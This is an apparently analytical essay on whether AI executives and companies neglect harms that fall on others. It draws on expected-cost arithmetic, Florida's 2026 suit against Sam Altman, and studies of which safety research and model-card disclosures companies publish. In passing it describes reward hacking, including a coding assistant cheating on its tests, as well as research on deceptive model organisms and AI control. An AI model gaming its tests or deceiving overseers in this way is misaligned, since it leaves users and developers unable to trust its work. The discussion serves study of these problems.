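The executive's share of the social cost is 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000. If the release would raise the value of the executive's stock by $1 billion, the personal gain is 10,000 times the personal loss. Counting people not yet born would make the social cost even higher.

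| Illustrative harm | Expected cost to everyone | Executive's own expected loss | Executive's fraction of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% added risk of extinction | $800 trillion | $100,000 | 1 in 8 billion |
| Fraud that falls evenly on 300 million people | $1 billion | About $3 | 1 in 300 million |
| Biased screening of poor tenants | $1 billion | $0 | None |

The shared-risk argument is right that an executive has far more to lose from extinction than from fraud. But the executive bears a *smaller fraction* of the total harm from extinction, because more people share it. The size of the personal loss may affect what an executive worries about, while whether the executive takes enough care depends on the fraction, just as a company's care depends on its internalised share. That fraction is close to zero in every row of the table.

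A weakness of this calculation is that the $10 million figure comes from what people accept for small risks. Hardly anyone would sell their life for that amount, and a billionaire would probably demand much more. An extra billion dollars also means less to someone who already has several, so an executive might refuse a 1% chance of death at any price the company could offer. But if the executive values their own life at $1 billion and the added risk is 1 in 10,000, their expected loss is again $100,000, which a large shareholder could easily accept. The expected loss to everyone together, still at $10 million per life, is $8 trillion. Valuing the executive's life more highly lowers the risk they will accept, but that risk is still much too high for everyone else.

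### Why leaders might race towards a danger they share

Some people argue that rational, well-informed developers have no incentive to race, because they would die in an AI catastrophe too. On this view, the main problem with AI is ignorance. Nobody can predict what widespread use of AI will do over decades, so developers may act unwisely without being selfish. If they are right, the remedy is research into what AI is likely to do, rather than a tax, which corrects selfish decisions.

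This reply has some force against the worked example. If a leader believed that one decision would create a 20% chance of killing their whole family, a larger shareholding would be a poor reason to go ahead. But leaders rarely see their own decision as creating the risk. Elon Musk, who had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening "whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

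Suppose a leader thinks the risk of extinction is 20% if everyone continues and 19.9% if their own company stops. Stopping reduces the leader's own chance of death by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 to them at $10 million per life, but $80 trillion to everyone together. If the leader thinks their company is more careful than its rivals, stopping might raise the risk, and then self-interest and concern for humanity both favour continuing. As in the economic model of the race to AGI, leaders who all reason this way can together create a risk that each would refuse to create alone.

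*If Anyone Builds It* considers this explanation partly true but overstated, and gives more weight to optimism and habit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, then added that this left a 75% to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Bridge engineers, by comparison, generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. People who discuss double-digit estimates of catastrophe at work may get used to them.

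Some executives may accept the arguments about extinction without imagining their own deaths, and so not feel their own exposure to the risk. A few may not mind the risk much. Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

The people who start AI companies may also be those least deterred by the shared risk. According to If Anyone Builds It, OpenAI's founders included none of the people who already worried in 2015 that controlling a superintelligent system would be very hard. If fear of death stops the ninety most worried of a hundred potential founders, the ten who go ahead are the ones it affects least. Selection can't be the full explanation, though, because stated worry did not keep everyone out. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence,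 although the sincerity of such statements is a separate question.

### Wealth and reputation

Executives are also exposed through the shares they own, which would lose value in a scandal. An executive who owns 5% of a company bears 5% of what it spends on safeguards and 5% of what it pays for harm, so the level of safeguard spending that costs the company least overall also costs the executive least. Share ownership therefore aligns an executive's financial interests with the company's, but even a large holding gives the executive no financial reason to prevent harm that the company doesn't pay for.

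According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, OpenAI's value rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in less than four years. A 1% holding would have gained more than $8 billion, ignoring dilution from new shares. The office's complaint also quotes a 2017 note in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Money can't motivate every leader equally, since Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI.

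Stock options, which give the holder a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, can make an executive less careful than the shareholders. Suppose a careful release would bring the share price to $110 for certain, while a rushed release would bring it to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. A shareholder prefers the careful release, because the rushed one averages $100. An executive with an option to buy at $100 gains $10 from the careful release and an average of $25 from the rushed one, because the option gains $50 if the price rises and can go unused if it falls.

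*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) studied companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration and found more product recalls where chief executives received more of their pay in options. The link was weaker for founders, which matters for AI because founders still run several of the leading companies. The correlation may not be causal, because boards that want fast growth may both grant more options and tolerate more haste.

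Bank chief executives' large shareholdings did not prevent the 2008 crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives matched shareholders' interests more closely, and some evidence that they did worse. The executives had not sold their shares in advance, and they lost heavily. They seem not to have seen the danger, which fits the view that even a strong personal incentive can fail when executives don't recognize the risk.

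Whether tying executives' pay directly to safety reduces harm depends on what the company measures. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, based part of its executives' 2010 bonuses on safety statistics such as injury rates. The rig exploded that April and killed 11 people, but the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by those statistics. An AI company that paid bonuses for fewer user complaints could make a similar mistake, because people don't complain about harms they don't know about.

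No known study measures how executives' personal exposure affects what AI companies prioritise. Researchers could start by comparing safety spending and release decisions before and after a leader's shareholding or legal position changed. But only a few companies are at the frontier, and most don't publish what they spend on addressing each kind of harm.

A chief executive can become known for a product that undressed women in photos or encouraged a teenager's suicide, and would have to live with that reputation. Extinction would leave nobody to blame them, but warning about it beforehand can make them look far-sighted. If Anyone Builds It suggests that some executives in 2015 won attention and tens of millions of dollars in funding by calling AI a world-ending issue. Concern for reputation could therefore lead the same person to talk about extinction and fix the present harms that are in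 the news, but neglect diffuse ones.

### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Legal liability is the only exposure that is clearly greater for present harms than for extinction, after which no one could bring a suit. Suits usually name the company, but in one filed on 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

Nine of the complaint's ten counts name Altman as well as OpenAI. Four of the nine allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection law. The other five allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The tenth count, for fraudulent misrepresentation, names only OpenAI. The harms include suicides, violence, addiction among teenagers, the collection of children's data, and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which two people died after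 the gunman had asked ChatGPT about guns and mass shootings.

To connect Altman with these harms, the state alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. It says OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a competing Google release and replaced months of testing with one week. It also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. These allegations matter because an executive isn't normally liable for everything a company does, but can be liable for wrongs they took part in.

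The complaint also makes a version of the shared-risk argument. It cites Altman's preparations for an AI disaster and concludes that he can plan for risks to himself but "cannot be bothered to consider the safety of people in Florida". The contrast is rhetorically effective but weak evidence of indifference, since someone can stockpile antibiotics and also care about strangers. The claims about the GPT-4o launch bear much more directly on whether Altman neglected other people's safety.

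The courts have so far dealt mainly with where to hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, before Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). It was then sent back to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the state consumer protection claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, September 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). A case about present harms could therefore restrict the development of future systems. State prosecutors are also conducting a separate criminal investigation, which they opened after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT (Florida Attorney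 General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

Florida is seeking damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. According to the complaint, tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. That is about 0.02% of OpenAI's value as given in the complaint, but it would be a serious loss for almost any individual.

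Altman might not have to pay damages himself, however. The main OpenAI companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets a company cover an executive's legal costs and damages in a suit like this one. The executive must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. Because this test concerns the company's interests and not the victims', an executive who rushed a launch to beat a rival might pass it. Delaware also lets companies buy insurance for liabilities that they aren't allowed to cover themselves. If OpenAI or an insurer paid, the suit would affect Altman's wealth little more than a suit against the company alone.

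Executives would still have some personal exposure even with insurance. Florida's courts don't let people insure themselves against punitive damages for their own misconduct, though another state's law may govern a Delaware company's policy. Executives would also have to serve any prison sentence and obey any injunction themselves. Testifying takes time, and internal messages may become public no matter who pays the lawyers.

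Personal liability could also give executives a reason to leave safety decisions to subordinates and keep their own views out of writing, if taking part in those decisions is what makes them liable. The complaint uses the defendants' own warnings to argue that Altman and OpenAI knew ChatGPT might cause harm, up to human extinction, and released it anyway. Executives who read that may decide it is safer to say less about present or future harms.

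## What company researchers publish

AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on preventing each kind of harm, so outsiders have counted their research papers. A paper can take months of skilled work, and its title and abstract usually show what the work was for. If companies do neglect harms to others, their researchers might write less about those harms than university researchers, who have no product to sell.

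### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of company and university research. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Most were in OpenAlex, a public research database. The team added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

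They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", which removed about half the papers, and had an OpenAI language model check the rest. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They also used a language model to sort these papers into eight categories. Because many papers have authors from several institutions, they divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on all subjects and the universities produced 3,578.

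Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (about a sixth) than of the universities' (an eighth). The complaint is about which safety problems companies choose. Their work concentrates on testing and on *alignment* (training a model to behave as people intend), both of which mostly concern the model before its release. Work on ethics and bias comes mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues claim that only academics now pay attention to it, though Microsoft, at least, still publishes on related subjects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews half a decade of studies on how companies handle such problems, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

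Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for keywords on high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6%). They call the companies' neglect severe, but the universities do only slightly better by this measure. Between 15% and 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with products already in use, again with little difference between the two groups.

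What companies choose to publish matters more than you would expect from the number of papers they publish, because other researchers build on those papers. The average company paper had 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper.

### Customers' problems and other people's

The neglect claim predicts that companies will study the faults that drive customers away and skip the ones that hurt third parties, which is more specific than predicting few papers overall. A rough test is to divide the number of papers on each topic by each group's total output.

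| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share of university output | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Persuasion and related behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
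| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The top and bottom rows fit the prediction well. Wrong answers annoy paying customers, and accuracy makes up about twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities' papers. Misinformation and phishing mostly hurt people who never chose the product, and companies devote about a third as large a share of their papers to them as universities do. If companies had matched the universities' shares, they would have published about 12 papers on accuracy instead of 24, and about 23 on misinformation instead of 8.

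Commercial incentives explain the results for finance and medicine less well. Banks and hospitals are customers, so a company that wants to sell to them has good reason to study mistakes there, yet companies publish proportionally less on both. Universities have medical schools, business schools and political scientists, which may fully explain the gaps in these two fields and might explain much of the gap on misinformation too. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research, so most of them presumably apply AI to those fields rather than study harm.

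Persuasion fits the prediction less well. A chatbot that flatters users may keep them talking longer, so companies might prefer not to study the subject, but the two groups' shares are nearly equal. But the category includes both *sycophancy*, a model's habit of agreeing with the user too readily, and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. Companies have a commercial reason to study reward hacking, because business customers will complain if a coding assistant cheats on its tests. Strauss and colleagues found nothing from either group on addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, where the company's interest and the user's are most clearly opposed.

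The counts are so small that three more company papers on persuasion would lift the companies' share well above the universities'. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 8 papers and 23, but the choice of keywords might. The keyword list also omits fake sexual images, and the collection leans towards papers on systems that produce text, so the table can't show whether companies neglected the kind of harm that Grok caused.

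### Research that companies keep to themselves

Liability may encourage companies to study a harm without publishing their findings. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, but company researchers had published only about two papers on copyright in more than five years. The companies had good reason to work on the problem, but they also had reason to keep quiet, since a paper showing that a model reproduces protected books would help the people suing them. A low number of papers may therefore reflect caution about lawsuits as well as neglect. The more a company expects to pay for a harm, the more it may want to keep its findings private.

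*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how a company can mislead through selective publication without fabricating results. It can publish studies of its product's benefits and leave out the harms, as tobacco companies did. It can also publish the fixes that worked, which gives an impression of steady progress whether or not the product is getting safer overall. Outsiders can rarely detect this without internal records. OpenAI has allegedly held back research, but counting published papers cannot show whether it did.

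Companies also have reasons to publish less that have little to do with who bears the harm. One is competition. The companies and universities together published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and the drop was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work to keep an advantage over its rivals. Another reason is that some safety research would help attackers if it were published.

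The count also omits some published papers. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, had no abstract for 92 papers, and missed the main version of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. They do not report having people check the language model's labels.

Publishing research doesn't show that a company acted on its findings. The five companies may also be unusually active, since *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) finds that most AI companies do little or no research on AI's ethical and social effects.

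### Safety research that also improves the product

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on large-scale accidents and misuse from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and considered whether each approach would help a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators, or make its products more useful.

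The most popular approach, with 31 papers, was better use of human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful. Another 19 were on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Its commercial value is less direct, though engineers find it easier to improve a system they understand.

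Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on *model organisms*, small AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous so they can study them. They suggest that such work could alarm the public and encourage new regulation. It might also make a company more likely to lose a negligence case, because it would show that the company knew about the danger. They found no papers on accidents that arise when several AI systems interact, and they note that it might be unclear which developer to blame for one. Diffuse harms are also hard to trace to one developer, so a company loses little by ignoring them.

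Commercial incentives seem to influence research on catastrophic risks too, as we would expect if the rival claim were true. However, the study's search missed relevant work that Google DeepMind had published on interacting systems, and a coding error in an earlier version wrongly excluded some papers. The study also leaves out present harms such as stereotyping and the leaking of personal data, so it can't show whether companies prefer to work on future dangers.

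Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and belief in existential risk, which they call "x-risk" ideology, both draw company researchers away from present harms. In their account, research on alignment and testing grew out of fears about future systems acting on their own. People with those fears look for danger inside the model and give less attention to the product built around it and the business that sells it. If they are right, making companies pay for more present harms would only partly correct the problem.

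Research on human feedback doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because it appeals both to people who fear extinction and to people who want a better chatbot. Approaches that appeal to only one group are more informative. Interpretability offers a weak and distant commercial return, and much of the work came from Anthropic, which Delaney and colleagues think may reflect that company's particular values and history. This suggests that belief affects what companies publish. But a company guided mainly by fear of catastrophe should also have favored model organisms and *control*, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to. The three companies had published one paper on the first and none on the second. Both fields were new in 2024, however, so researchers may not have had time to study them much.

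### Harms that universities neglect too

Some present harms get little attention from anyone, whatever motivates company researchers. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 for research on addiction to chatbots and on *deskilling*, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. The 2025 conferences published about 18,000 papers, of which more than 2,000 concerned safety and 10 concerned cognitive or mental health. Companies also gave these harms little attention in the documents they publish with new models.

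As the economic models predict, companies have little reason to study harms that users don't notice, and a chatbot that told people to take a break would lose traffic. But the conferences also publish university research, and professors don't earn more when people spend longer with chatbots. Commercial incentives therefore can't explain why academics ignored the subject, unless companies influence what academics study.

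Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five causes for the pattern: regulation, corporate incentives, how visible a harm is, how easy it is to make progress on, and the industry's influence over academic research. They acknowledge in a footnote that this list is "heavily based on our perception", so these are hypotheses. Visibility and ease of progress could explain much of the pattern even without a profit motive. A researcher can test a filter for offensive language on thousands of sentences in a day, whereas deskilling may take months to appear, and studying it requires human volunteers.

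Chalkidis and Søgaard also missed some company research on these harms because it wasn't in the conference proceedings they searched, though they discuss it elsewhere in their paper. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Alex Tamkin, an Anthropic researcher, and Judy Hanwen Shen ran a programming experiment with 52 people and found that those given AI help understood the code less well. Both studies reported results unfavorable to the companies' products, which is some evidence against the neglect claim, though two studies are few for products with so many users.

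*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the newest and largest count, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers sorted the papers with language models and checked the labels against another model, and one of the researchers judged the cases where the models disagreed. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics research, which had 1,213. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers used evidence from systems already in use. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, although several ethics papers found that safety measures such as hate-speech filters harm speakers of African American English.

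Part of the contrast comes from how Silva and Oduro defined the two categories. They assigned discrimination and loss of privacy to ethics, and misuse, misalignment and catastrophe to safety, so ethics papers were bound to mention people more often. Research on stopping a model from helping fraudsters may protect many people even if the paper's abstract mentions none of them.

Few of the safety papers dealt with catastrophic risks, contrary to a common view of the field. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, were about control, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters concerned interpretability, alignment training, or attacks that researchers use to find faults in models. Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers as safety research grew, although its share fell somewhat at the general AI conferences. Silva and Oduro do not separate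 company authors from university ones, so these figures describe the whole field and can't be used to test whether companies are worse.

### When the comparison group isn't independent

Comparing companies with universities works best if universities choose their research topics freely. If companies influence those choices, commercial incentives could have a large effect on both groups even when the difference between them is small.

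Research on social media suggests how commercial incentives might affect what company researchers publish. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), 49% of published research in the area has ties to industry. Those ties are common in studies of how people share misinformation and rare in studies of how platforms work, which are more likely to reveal harm that the platforms cause. Social media companies thus support research on misinformation, while AI companies publish relatively little on it. The difference makes sense if studies of sharing direct attention to users' choices and away from the product's design. A paper's topic is therefore a poor guide to whether its findings would embarrass a company.

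In AI, Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between the companies and universities they studied, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. Companies more plausibly influence academic research through their control over data. They hold records of people's conversations with their chatbots, while outsiders rely on incidents reported in the news and a few old collections of conversations. Academics who get more access may need the company's approval to publish. Research on chatbot addiction would need these records, so companies may be partly responsible for the universities' silence on it. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted that industry research was neutral or rigorous, but they also valued the companies' access to large amounts of data from real use.

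Strauss and colleagues recommend giving approved researchers access to these records, with safeguards for users' privacy and legal protection for companies that take part. The records could contain evidence of bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, so a company that opened them without legal protection would be helping anyone who wanted to sue.

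## What companies test and disclose when they release a model

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a *model card* or *system card*, which describes the tests it ran and their results. These documents are more closely tied to the company's product decisions than its research papers are, because each one covers a system that people are about to use. Customers and regulators seldom run their own tests and mostly rely on what the developer publishes. If a document doesn't mention a test, the company may still have run it without publishing the result.

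### Scores for seven kinds of social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers the release documents for 186 models and 183 later sources, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. The version revised for a 2026 machine-learning conference includes 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders.

They checked each document for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, the financial cost of building the model, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Financial cost counts towards the average, though it is hardly a harm to others. A document scored 0 on a subject it didn't cover, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand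 the test and its limits. First-party evaluations, in which developers test their own models, averaged 0.72, compared with 2.62 for third-party evaluations, which outsiders carry out.

These averages exaggerate the gap. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies by subject, so a study that ignored bias was left out of the bias sample, while a company that ignored it scored 0. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers tend to insist that authors explain their methods. Seven Meta releases, from OPT in 2022 to Llama 4 in 2025, average 1.1 if missing subjects count as 0 and 1.9 if they are excluded. Much of the gap therefore comes from subjects that companies leave out altogether.

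The release documents alone average 0.55. The figure of 0.72 appears to include another 191 evaluations that companies published later, when the results were less useful to anyone choosing a model. For example, OpenAI published its first fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

The scores measure how much detail a document contains, not how good the test was. Individual researchers assigned the scores, with spot checks, and nobody calculated how often two scorers would agree. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

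### Less detail on emissions and bias

The table gives average scores for release documents on three of the subjects. The figures for 2022 and 2023 combine the quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

| Released | Models | Bias | Environment | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.76 | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 2024, first quarter | 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
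| 2024, second quarter | 15 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| 2024, third quarter | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 2024, fourth quarter | 19 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 2025, first quarter | 14 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 2025, second quarter | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 2025, third quarter | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 1.36 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest. Much of the drop came between late 2022 and early 2023, as ChatGPT's success was setting off commercial competition in language models, though the 2022 average is based on only 17 models. Bias reporting held up until mid-2024 and then fell sharply. Reporting on bias and sensitive content recovered in the third quarter of 2025, but environmental reporting did not. The recovery may reflect only a few models, because four detailed reports among 11 models would be enough to produce an average of 1.09.

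An average can also fall without any company reporting less, if more of the new models come from companies that never reported much. For instance, Chinese developers' release documents average 0.31, compared with 0.70 for American ones. Comparing each company's newer models with its older ones avoids this problem. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but 1 for Llama 4. Google scored 3 for Gemini 1.5, 0 for Gemini 2.0 and 1 for Gemini 2.5. The decline in environmental reporting was less uniform, since Meta still scored 3 on it for Llama 4.

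Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a non-profit coalition's review of 13 developers, warns that the developers increasingly share information in private. Governments may therefore be receiving some of the information that developers no longer publish.

### What developers gave as reasons

To find out why the scores looked like this, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, five of them from for-profit companies. One of the five, who works on model design in the United States, described almost exactly what the neglect claim predicts, saying that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

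The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". This motive is slightly different, because the company was avoiding a subject that had become awkward to discuss, regardless of whom the bias harmed. It may have kept testing for bias in private. Another interviewee, who develops evaluations at a company in Canada, similarly said that companies published nothing about emissions because the environment had become a touchy subject and they didn't want to look bad.

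Toxic content gets more attention than bias and unequal performance. A university researcher said that companies understand toxicity as a risk to their reputation, while the other two problems are less obvious to them. A screenshot of an offensive reply can damage a company's image, but someone who gets slightly worse answers in their own dialect may never find out that other people get better ones. An interviewee from a start-up gave the less commercial reason that researchers have better data and methods for measuring sensitive content. Both reasons could be true, and either could explain the extra attention.

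These interviews are the study's most direct evidence of motive, but there isn't much of it. Each lasted about half an hour. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and showed them charts of the trends before asking them to explain them. The interview guide also suggested possible barriers, including legal risk and harm to reputation. The two frankest admissions came from one person, whose reference to "places like OpenAI and Anthropic" suggests that they worked at neither.

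### Developers with nothing to sell

Overall, universities and non-profit groups that release models report only a little more than companies do, which suggests that profit is not the main reason reporting is limited.

| Developer | Models | Bias | Unequal performance | Environment | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | 0.38 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Non-profits | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
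| Companies | 155 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Government-affiliated bodies | 11 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Companies score highest on bias, the subject critics most often accuse them of neglecting. They do much worse than universities and non-profits on the environment, where commercial incentives are a more convincing explanation. But openness may account for part of that difference, because developers who let anyone download their models tend to report more about environmental impact, and nearly all the university and non-profit models can be downloaded.

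The similar totals may also have different causes. One interviewee suggested that non-profits test less because they have less money. The largest companies don't have that excuse, so a score of 0.55 reflects worse on their priorities than on a small research group's. The comparison shows only that lacking a profit motive isn't enough to produce good reporting.

Companies in the same market also differ widely. Meta and Google average about 1.2, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI, the company behind Grok, scored 0 on every subject for all three of its models. All of these companies have some commercial reason to stay quiet about harm to other people, so something else must explain why some publish so much more than others.

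A lack of good tests is another possible cause. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that tests for several ethical and social risks were lacking, and that few tests covered images, sound or video. The researchers all worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from this explanation. One of the interviewees, who evaluates models for a company in France, also complained that designing new tests takes a lot of time.

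A lack of methods may explain the low scores on privacy, but it can't explain the fall in environmental reporting, since companies were publishing those figures in 2022. It is also a poor excuse for saying so little about data workers. A company doesn't need a benchmark to report how many people it hired, where they live and what it paid them, and Reuel and colleagues list existing standards for such reports. Only 12% of first-party reports covered this labour, and none of the outside evaluations did, because outsiders don't have the records. The contractors who filter violent material therefore depend on the companies they work for to disclose how the work harms them.

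### Openness towards customers

Developers readily publish test results that help sell a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report results on tests of ability, such as programming, but few do so for tests of responsible behaviour.

Companies' general openness has declined too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which revised its criteria and added four companies in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). Still, scores fell for most companies included in both years. Anthropic lost 5 points and OpenAI 14, while Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.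 Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use.

A company that answers its customers' questions about a model has not necessarily tested it for harm to anyone else. The three companies with the highest transparency scores, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This makes commercial sense, because a bank can ask how a model works before it signs a contract. But in the study by Reuel and colleagues, the same three companies average 0.71, 0.14 and 0.29 on social impacts. Meta has a low transparency score but the highest social-impact average of any developer. The two studies cover different releases, and the social-impact averages for IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are based on four models in total.

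Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a very high one. If so, bad publicity will push a company to disclose about as much as its rivals do and no more.

### Who tests for catastrophe

Reuel and colleagues left out reports that developers produced with specialist evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because most of those reports covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. No known study scores release documents on both catastrophic risks and near-term harms using the same scale, so any comparison has to combine separate sources.

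Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about tests for dangerous abilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people with little expertise carry out key steps in creating a biological threat. It used long virology tasks it had developed with SecureBio, an outside organisation, and ran the final tests on the version it released. It did not test for chemical weapons. By contrast, the nine Anthropic releases in the social-impact study all scored 0 on environmental costs and data labour.

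For Anthropic at least, this is the opposite of what the rival claim predicts. Sincere fear of catastrophe is one explanation, but there are also commercial ones. A test for dangerous biological knowledge also measures skill in biology, so even an alarming result shows customers that the model is capable, while a poor result on a bias test has no such promotional value. Some laws also favour tests for catastrophic risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess these risks.

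Other companies have different priorities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company whose safety policy lists bias and unlawful discrimination as hazards but omits, without explanation, the risk of losing control of AI. Companies that test for catastrophic risks can still be unprepared for them. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index of nine companies found the industry failing on existential safety.

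Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and the funders of those organisations. It found that 68% were internal, leaving an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their other funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

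Many of these outsiders specialise in risks from very capable systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes Apollo Research as focusing on deception by AI models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on tests of a model's inner workings. Academics who study bias usually have to wait until a model is public and then test it without the developer's help. Both groups are third parties, but only evaluators with access before release can give a company a reason to delay it.

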